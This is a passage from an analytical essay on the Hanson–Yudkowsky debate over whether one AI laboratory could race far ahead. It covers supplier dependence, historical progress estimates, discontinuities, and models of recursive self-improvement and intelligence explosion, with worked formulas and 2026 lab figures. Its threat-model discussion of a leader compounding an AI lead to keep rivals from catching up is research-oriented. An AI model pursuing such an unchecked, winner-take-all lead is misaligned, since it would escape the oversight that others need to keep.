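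Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. Smaller laboratories depend on even more partners. OpenAI got most of its early computing capacity from Microsoft, its main investor, and planned its own data centres, called Stargate, with the investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. In 2023 one of the review's commenters wrote that some of OpenAI's products, and probably some of its experiments, were waiting for Nvidia's newest chips.

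Laboratories buy data too. Firms such as Surge AI pay people to write and check examples. Others sell training environments, such as a copy of an online shop or an office program, where an AI can practise a task and a program can mark the result. Developers also put a lot of their own work into data. 1a3orn noted that Google's paper on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, lists 18 authors for its data section, which is more than for its architecture section but fewer than for its infrastructure section.

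Most of these inputs can be bought, and commenters on the review disagreed about what that implies. One thought Hanson had a clear advantage on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Another argued that if Hanson were right, the companies or governments that could spend the most on chips would have the best models, but that firms with skilled researchers could usually raise enough money to get close to the best. The second argument doesn't really count against dependence on a market, because a laboratory that has to raise money from investors to buy chips depends on the markets for both capital and chips, even if its researchers attracted the investors.

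### Whether partners would hold a leader back

Dependence on partners could slow a leader even if none of its discoveries leaked. A laboratory that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and its investors will want to know what it is doing. It also has to serve customers, and every answer from a language model uses computing power that the laboratory could have used for research. A video service, by contrast, can serve an extra viewer at very little cost. If rivals are less than a year behind, they will undercut the laboratory when it tries to charge as much for an AI programmer as a human programmer earns.

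OpenAI's board had formal control, but it could not easily act against Microsoft, the laboratory's main supplier of money and computers. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and he was back in his job within days.

These limits would weaken once an AI could earn or build whatever its developer needed. They also apply less to a laboratory owned by a rich company. DeepMind did not have to sell AlphaGo Zero, because Google could fund it from its other businesses. DeepMind could keep the trained program to itself and still publish the method.

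A laboratory without such a parent faces a trade-off between earning income and protecting its lead. If it sells access to its best model, rivals can collect the answers and train their own models on them (distillation). If it keeps the model for internal use, such as its own research, it gives up the income. It can also sell access but hide the design. In 2023 a commenter on the review remarked that outsiders did not know how GPT-4 worked. Hiding the design slows down anyone who wants to copy the method but does not stop distillation.

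### One large model instead of many specialists

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier thinks that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, and that people therefore overrate individual intelligence. He expects most of the value of AI to come from products that adapt a model to what particular users need. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes these views to dispute them.

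The essay argues that people need markets because they can't combine their minds. They specialise and trade because nobody can learn every profession or copy a colleague's skills directly, whereas an AI can do both. According to the essay, specialised AIs for medicine or law sometimes beat the leading general models, but within months a new general model incorporates whatever made them better. The best models from the big laboratories are the best at almost every task that AI can do, with Go given as one of the few exceptions. Making a good product is also a skill, so a general AI could learn that too.

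If this is right, it counts against Hanson's picture of many specialised suppliers, but not against his claim that discoveries spread. The essay says that companies quickly absorb each other's innovations. A few general models could then replace most of the specialists while staying close to one another in ability. However, the essay gives no measurements to support its claim about absorption, and a general model that learns from specialists' data still depends on someone to produce that data.

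Several commenters objected that a general model is useful only when it has the context of a particular job. A model working for a hospital needs information about its patients, staff and rules, so a million copies in different jobs would in effect be a million specialists. The essay's author replied that this context is usually small, because people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and much of that time goes into general professional skills that the AI would already have. That is plausible for a new employee's basic duties, but less so for confidential plans and internal documents, which one commenter mentioned and which a company would not want to share with every other user of the model.

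The essay also claims that an AI could pass on a new skill by sharing the relevant weights, like copying a file. Copying a whole model is that easy, but the example of the two apple networks shows why it is harder to copy one skill into a separately trained model. One commenter added that copies of the same model could also become incompatible if each kept updating its weights as it worked. The copies could still share what they had learned as written notes, or the developer could replace them all with clones of the most useful one.

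Exchange is therefore likely to be easier within one company's family of models than between companies. In 2008 Yudkowsky had already made an exception for AIs of the same design whose builders deliberately equipped them to trade. If a laboratory learned to combine the experience of a million copies working for different customers, each copy could benefit from what all the others had learned, while a rival would have to collect similar experience for itself. The laboratory would still need those customers, but serving them would widen its lead.

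## How fast progress has been and how large its jumps are

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast AI is improving and whether it improves steadily or in a few large jumps. Hanson had estimated the rate of progress years before AlphaGo Zero appeared. At that rate, human-level AI was probably centuries away.

### An estimate of centuries

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson looked back on the field he had worked in from 1985 to 1993. A program that described short videos in sentences was the demonstration that impressed him most at a conference that summer. Human judges found that 26.7 per cent of the sentences were true and only 7.9 per cent described an event that stood out in the video.

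He guessed that in twenty years AI had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way from its starting point to human ability, at least in the areas he knew best, which involved probability. He asked a few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years, and they roughly agreed. Neither he nor they had noticed any acceleration.

If researchers have covered a fraction f of the distance in t years and continue at the same average rate, the time they still need is

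$$T = \frac{t}{f} - t$$

An answer of 10 per cent in twenty years implies 200 years for the whole distance, with 180 to go. An answer of 5 per cent implies 400 years, with 380 to go.

Over the next five years Hanson put the same question to other experts he met. These are some of their answers, with the remaining time worked out from the formula:

| Expert | Field | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
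|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Grasping by robots | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Explanations that people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI) for Hanson's sample of about 15 experts. An answer of 5 per cent given in 2012 produces exactly this figure. The calculation assumes that progress continues at its past average rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

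The same calculation on 107 answers from a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gave a very different result, a median of 36 years. AI Impacts found that experience explained part of the difference, because Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The eight people in the larger survey with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years gave a median of 24. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, but the same pattern would appear if most of the progress was recent.

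The answers about acceleration suggest that much of it was. In the larger survey, 67 per cent of respondents said progress in their subfield was speeding up. Only four of Hanson's experts said so, but all four answered in 2014 or later.

The constant rate is also hard to reconcile with the growth of computing power. If the computing available to AI researchers grew a thousandfold in the twenty years a typical answer covers, another 372 years at that pace would multiply it by 1,000^18.6, or about 10^56, far more than any computer on Earth could supply. So computing power can't keep growing as it did, and the experts' percentages can't simply be extended as if it would.

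When growth is exponential, the fraction of the distance covered early on is a poor guide to the time left. If £1 doubles every year, it becomes £32 after five years, which is 3 per cent of £1,024. Hanson's formula would then predict another 160 years to reach £1,024, but it takes only five more.

Hanson allowed that his estimate of centuries could shrink if the economy grew faster. He pointed out elsewhere that three centuries are about twenty doublings of the world economy at its present pace. If the economy doubled every month, twenty doublings would take less than two years. His estimate is therefore compatible with the very fast growth he expected from a future economy, but only if something else, such as software copies of human brains, speeds up the economy first.

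Some of the answers look much too low in hindsight. Mitchell's field includes puzzles such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". In one informal test, an OpenAI language model solved nine out of ten of these puzzles. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field needs centuries, though it doesn't show that the model is as good as people at every kind of analogy. Hanson's method may have done better in robotics, where progress has been slower.

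### Hanson's later view of speed

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that the AI boom at the time did not look different from earlier ones. He argued that nobody knew how much research human-level AI still needed, and that without unusually large advances there was little reason to think it was only five years away. In a later debate, he said it was "not at all crazy" to think that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

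In November 2026 he returned to the question in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. He wrote that the acceleration might be a one-time jump or a result of companies training for the tests. Even supposing that AI would soon become far better at mathematics and programming, he bet that it would still take decades to spread through most of the economy.

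In 2012 he estimated how long AI would take to reach human ability, but his new estimate is mostly about how long a very able AI would take to learn and do other jobs. Economists have seen such delays with earlier technologies that had many uses.

Hanson's economic evidence is mixed. He noted that total pay for programmers had not risen noticeably, although economists would expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive. A reader replied that many software engineers had recognised the benefits of AI agents only about a year earlier, so employers had not yet been through a full round of pay reviews and hiring plans. Hanson also wrote that AI companies' revenue had levelled off, but other reviews from 2026 suggest otherwise. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours' *What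 the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* listed exploding revenue as its first piece of evidence.

### Lumps in firms and in nations

Progress can be fast but too even for one team to get far ahead. Hanson therefore also asked how lumpy progress was. Innovation is lumpy if the gain for a given effort varies widely, so that a few discoveries account for much of the total gain. He set out his view in 2016, after an earlier version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

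Hanson thought that large lumps were rare and that most value came from many small ones. Lumps even out when many teams' gains are added together, which was the point of his comparison between firms and nations. A simple calculation, which is not Hanson's, shows how strong this effect can be. If n teams make independent gains with mean m and spread s, the spread of their total, relative to its mean, is

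$$\frac{s}{m\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose teams' gains are independent and each has a standard deviation of twice its average. The standard deviation of the total gain is then 200 per cent of its average for one team, 20 per cent for a hundred teams and 2 per cent for ten thousand.

The smoothing depends on the gains being independent. If one discovery helps every team at once, adding more teams doesn't smooth out its effect. In the example, if any two teams' gains have a correlation of 0.25, the relative spread stays at about 100 per cent however many teams there are. But a shared discovery makes the whole nation jump, without putting any one team ahead. A local foom would need a discovery that is large, useful in many fields and available to only one team.

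Hanson accepted that such a discovery was possible. To him, people who expected a foom seemed to believe that AI software differed from other software, perhaps because it depended more on mathematics and basic theory. He couldn't see the difference, so he asked them to compile a formal dataset of software projects and innovations. It would show whether some group of AI programs had larger and more general gains than usual. One could then estimate the chance that a small team would end up with a large share of the world's AI power. He thought this chance was above zero but got too much attention.

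One reader of his essay offered a small example of the data he wanted. In Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, a program had recently won a long-standing challenge to beat the best human players. A paper on it broke down the roughly 400 Elo points the program had gained in the previous year. Two changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many others added less.

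The two largest changes made up about 40 per cent of the gain. Either alone would raise a player's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50 to about 61 per cent, while all the changes together would raise it to about 91 per cent. This is close to what Hanson expected, since no single change made up most of the gain. Progress in language models looks lumpier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest changes made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains in training efficiency they could explain. But both examples measure technical performance, while Hanson also wanted to know about economic value, and two cases are far from the dataset he asked for.

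### How to measure a jump

A lump is large compared with other innovations, and a discontinuity is large compared with the earlier trend. One can measure a discontinuity in years, by asking how long normal progress would have taken to produce the same result:

$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{expected}}}{\text{earlier gain per year}}$$

Suppose the speed record for some vehicle has risen by 5 km/h a year for decades, and a new design then beats last year's record by 100 km/h. Normal progress would have added 5 km/h, so the design is 95 km/h above the trend. At 5 km/h a year, that is a discontinuity of 19 years.

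Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, is a recent case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The model came two months after Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the score rose by more than eight months' worth of earlier progress, a discontinuity of a little over six months.

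The essay converts the rise into about 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon. Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks that take people about 12 hours, so the new model's horizon would be about 87 hours (12 × 2^2.86), more than two working weeks. This figure was calculated from the index, not measured on tasks of that length. Todd also warned that Mythos was a single data point, and that the jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

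The size of a discontinuity also depends on whether one measures a program's techniques or its performance. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go strength.

### Whether weaker systems would give warning

By 2021 Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his central prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, so people would notice the change well before the fastest growth began. Christiano still gave a fast take-off a chance of about one in three.

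Christiano is mainly concerned with how much warning the world gets, while Hanson is mainly concerned with how evenly ability is spread. Output could double in four years and then again in one, as Christiano expects, even if a single company produced most of the growth.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an extremely powerful one and would already have large effects. Yudkowsky accepted that earlier systems would exist but doubted that they would matter much, because an earlier machine can contain 95 per cent of the technology and have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were not just slower versions of their first successful aeroplane. He also thought that regulation would keep many useful AI systems out of the economy, so output might stay on trend until the world ended.

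Their other disagreement was about where big jumps happen. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. It scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best method after the same amount of practice. One outside estimate was that a version of DeepMind's MuZero would need about four times as much practice to match it. Yudkowsky thought a jump of this size, if real, might falsify Christiano's view.

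Christiano replied that few people had been trying to learn Atari games from so little practice. He expected jumps to be rare where many people were already making steady progress, and valuable fields to attract many people. He predicted that anything close to transforming the world would have far more work behind it than the language models of 2021 did. He therefore saw a small jump in a neglected field as weak evidence against his view, but a clever idea that produced a major application in such a field would seriously challenge it.

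He also objected to having his view judged by isolated events that he would have given a 10 per cent chance. Suppose that twenty benchmarks each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a surprising jump in a year. The chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent, and the average number is two. Someone who reports only the jumps can make progress look sudden in a field where it is mostly smooth. But Yudkowsky reasonably complained that Christiano gave too few concrete examples of what his view ruled out.

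By 2026 leading AI models were no longer a neglected field, so Christiano's reason for excusing EfficientZero no longer applied to them.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability. The researchers fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. They found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

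METR found something similar at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November 2026 estimated that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one. Measured as a discontinuity, this is a gain of about one year over the old trend, built up over a year.

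Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's more cautious overall estimate, that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving others a road map for going faster.

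Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with no change in speed before or after it, but that the unreleased models make this much less plausible. A single step would fit Hanson's idea of a lump, after which the old pace returns, while a lasting change in speed would affect every later year.

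Not everyone accepts that the pace has changed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September 2026 before METR's report, Naam expected extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies but saw no sign of a sudden explosion. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress now costs more.

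*Iron Makes Iron* mentions another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both can be true, because if compute had been growing tenfold a year all along, it could account for most of the progress without explaining why progress had sped up.

A doubled pace fits neither man's original view well. Hanson's estimate assumed no acceleration, and neither he nor the colleagues he asked in 2012 had seen any in twenty years. A foom of the kind Yudkowsky described would compress decades of progress into weeks or months, while Anthropic has made two years of progress in one.

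### Sudden scores from steady gains

Progress looks much more sudden in mathematics than in these figures. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had seen in the previous decade. He called this an extremely alarming warning shot for many people and asked what would happen if AI research went the same way.

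A surge like this doesn't require an equally sudden change in the underlying ability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is constant, but people notice the AI only when it surpasses human intelligence.

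Benchmark scores can behave in a similar way. Suppose that a model's ability is x, that every problem on a test has difficulty d, and that the chance of solving one follows a logistic curve:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-d)}}$$

The curve is almost flat when ability is far below or far above the difficulty, and steepest when the two are equal. Suppose the difficulty is 12, the leader's ability rises by 1 a month, and a rival is three months behind.

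| Month | Leader's ability | Leader's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 9 | 9 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 12 | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| 15 | 15 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 18 | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The leader's score rises from about 5 to 95 per cent in six months, although its ability improves no faster than before. If the problems varied widely in difficulty, the score would rise more gradually, because the model would solve the easy ones long before the hard ones. An index that combines many tests rises more smoothly for the same reason.

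Long tasks can produce a jump even when they are not all equally difficult. A proof with 50 steps fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the proof 0.5 per cent of the time, if errors are independent and it never corrects them. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Users would see the model go from useless to reliable, while researchers would see its error rate per step fall tenfold twice.

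Both calculations support Yudkowsky's point that smooth technical progress can have sudden effects, but they give less support to a local foom. In the table, the leader is 45 percentage points ahead in month 12 but less than 5 ahead in month 18, although its lead in ability stays at three months. So a rival that is only slightly behind can score far lower on a new test and nearly catch up within half a year. The leader gets a lasting advantage only if it can use the new ability during those few months to stop the rival from following.

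## Whether AI that does AI research makes a local foom likelier

A laboratory that is a few months ahead could use that time to have its AI design a better one. This is recursive self-improvement, which was Yudkowsky's main argument in 2008 for a foom. LessWrong's *recursive self improvement* contrasts this with human progress, in which people have improved their lives enormously by passing on knowledge but have never learned to redesign their own brains.

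By 2017 Yudkowsky relied less on this argument, because AlphaGo Zero had shown foom-like speed without designing any AI. Some critics thought he should never have relied on it so much. One of them, Richard Ngo, had suggested that Yudkowsky's focus on recursive self-improvement was a sign of poor reasoning. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger reply to Ngo.

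Hanson accepts that AI will improve AI, but he expects the gains to spread and the whole industry to speed up together. So even if AI research becomes extremely fast once AI does it, a single laboratory might not pull away from the others.

### When the loop speeds up

Better software can go back into research almost at once, while better chips have to wait for factories. Most recent work therefore asks whether software alone could produce an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think it could. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

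$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

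If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. If λ is 0.4 instead, the exponent is −0.1 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last.

These small differences add up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, then take 30 months in the first case and 56 in the second. The eleventh takes two months in the first case and eight in the second.

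The equation supports Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would either peter out or run away, since growth stays steady only if λ and β are exactly equal. But it can run away slowly. When λ is 0.6, progress takes about four and a half years to become ten times as fast. That would transform the world, but it is much slower than the weeks or hours he had in mind.

Chan and colleagues calculate much faster progress using estimates based on three areas of AI research. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 24 per cent less time than the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

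The estimates behind this are weak. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The data come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware. The researchers who made the estimates discuss this last problem and note that it would make the estimate too high.

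### Chips for experiments

The equation's most important omission is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already run about 20 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems needed no more computing power to run than today's. They divide the 10 trillion tokens the company can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 a model produces in doing a day's worth of human research. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. But 20 million researchers would have to share the experimental chips that a few thousand people use now.

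Suppose instead that research effort in the model depends equally on researchers and experimental computing, so that doubling the researchers alone multiplies effort by only √2. With computing fixed, the exponent λ − β becomes λ/2 − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent falls from 0.1 to −0.2. The same software gains then no longer speed progress up, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

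Nobody knows how closely real research resembles this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It might if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues on Transformers suggest that the advantage of a new design may hardly show at small scale.

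Data could be a bottleneck as well, mainly in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
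- The gain in research effort from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the quantity that nobody has measured well.
- The response of the index to more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about twelve times as productive.

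So the loop was probably not sustaining itself during that period. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point is rising, so the figure for the latest models could already be much higher.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that it is good at, and then the remaining parts hold back progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one process's use to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to zero would lower the total only to 50, so improving that process alone can at most halve the total.

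### More capable or cheaper

In the simple equation, enough poor researchers can replace one excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

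For an explosion, AI has to get cheaper to run and learn to do more tasks, and both have to happen fast enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks it can't do limit progress, however many copies are running. A laboratory whose AI only learns to do more tasks has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability each by its return, which must be above 1. The return on efficiency is 1.07, because the computing power needed for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs a human. After removing the progress that came from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45.

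He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the runs. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the runs, and knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The high figure for capability is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that METR's 96 timed tasks have the same spread of lengths as tasks in real AI research, and that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Debugging contradicts the second assumption, since models still fail at some short problems that experienced people solve. The simulation also leaves out computing power for training and experiments, so even the runs in which both returns exceed 1 may overstate the case for an explosion.

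Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has contributed so far, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead if they continued.

### How long one round takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI can't use a better successor until someone has built it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time. In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so the computers would reach infinite speed after four years.

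Ord shows that growth becomes infinite in a finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks quickly towards zero. If a round always takes at least a month, there are at most twelve rounds a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential, with each round bringing a larger percentage gain than the last.

An AI can already complete some rounds of improvement in seconds by rewriting the software tools around it, but this affects only a small part of the system and soon stops helping. Designing a better training process takes months, and the training run can take three months or more. Replacing the machines that make chips takes decades.

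Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people and the rounds got shorter, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. A rival following the same path would fall furthest behind during the fast part. It could catch up after the leader levelled off, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop it.

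### What the laboratories measure

The laboratories report rapid automation of their own research. According to figures that Chan and colleagues collected, AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

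For the second measure, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. It published only the totals, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain. The remaining tasks limit how much faster the work can go. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, and staff spent all their time on the rest, they would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90 per cent they would be 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Most of the speed-up would therefore come as the last tasks were automated, when people might have stopped watching the percentage.

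Other measures are hard to translate into research progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily better. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months, which shows how much the company values them but doesn't measure what they have achieved.

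Tests of research skill give mixed results. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, while models released in 2025 had only matched them. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If an AI often has the better idea but can't find out why an experiment failed, it still needs a person for that part of the work, which then moves at human speed.

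### What a four-month lead is worth

None of these models contains a rival, so they can't settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A could be the quality of one laboratory's software, or of software that everybody shares. For two laboratories on the same path, the earlier formula for a lead still applies, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead/doubling time):

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 weeks |
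|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 week | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A four-month lead is realistic, since Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that freely available models trail the best closed ones by about that much. With a four-month doubling time, the leader would be twice as far along, which a rival could offset with twice as many chips. If the doubling time were two weeks, the rival would need 400 times as many chips, which is more than any rival could buy.

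This can happen even if the lead in months doesn't grow. By Chan and colleagues' estimates, a rival four months behind starts with software about half as good as the leader's. Seventeen months later, when progress is ten times as fast, the leader's software is about 24 times as good as that of a rival still four months behind. Ord agrees that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, and thinks it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

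By the relation in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a factor of 400 in software corresponds to about 39 points on the Epoch index, more than twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be an enormous advantage in anything the index measures, though not a 400-fold gain in power. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate first in narrow skills such as mathematics and programming, where it can check its own answers. A laboratory could then be years ahead in software engineering but still need other firms to test drugs, build factories and negotiate with customers, which would not yet be a foom by Hanson's standard.

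### What could keep rivals close

Sharing would help the followers most. Suppose five laboratories have the same number of chips and equally good software, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. Four share every discovery and the fifth keeps its work secret. The four together have four times the loner's research effort, so they progress about 2.3 times (4^0.6) as fast. To grow at their rate, the loner would need software 4,096 times as good as theirs. With the higher returns that Chan and colleagues use, it would still need software about 145 times as good. This supports what Hanson said in 2008 about loners who compete with a group, but only if the group actually shares its discoveries.

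Some AI researchers doubt that laboratories would share so freely. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting internal use was that a release would help competitors. Many also said a company would get more from its chips by running AI models that do research than by serving customers. The sample was small, and the interviewers had recruited some participants because they had published on self-improvement.

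Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation, but it doesn't stop employees from talking or changing jobs. Some participants mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting, and one pointed out that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year, which is hard without a product to show investors. A company might sell a weaker model and keep its best one internal, in which case rivals would still learn something, but always from an older system.

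As progress speeds up, leaks and other copying must also speed up to keep rivals close to the leader. A rival that needs a month to obtain and use the leader's discoveries is only slightly behind when quality doubles every four months, but behind by a factor of 4.5 when it doubles every two weeks. If the rival also needs a three-month training run, it can't get much closer than three months behind the leader.

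Shared suppliers would do less to keep rivals close in this kind of explosion than in ordinary AI progress. The leader would improve its software using chips it already had, so it would not need larger orders that others might notice or refuse. A data-centre owner could still switch the machines off. If the leader's AI designed better chips instead, the leader would again depend on a manufacturer.

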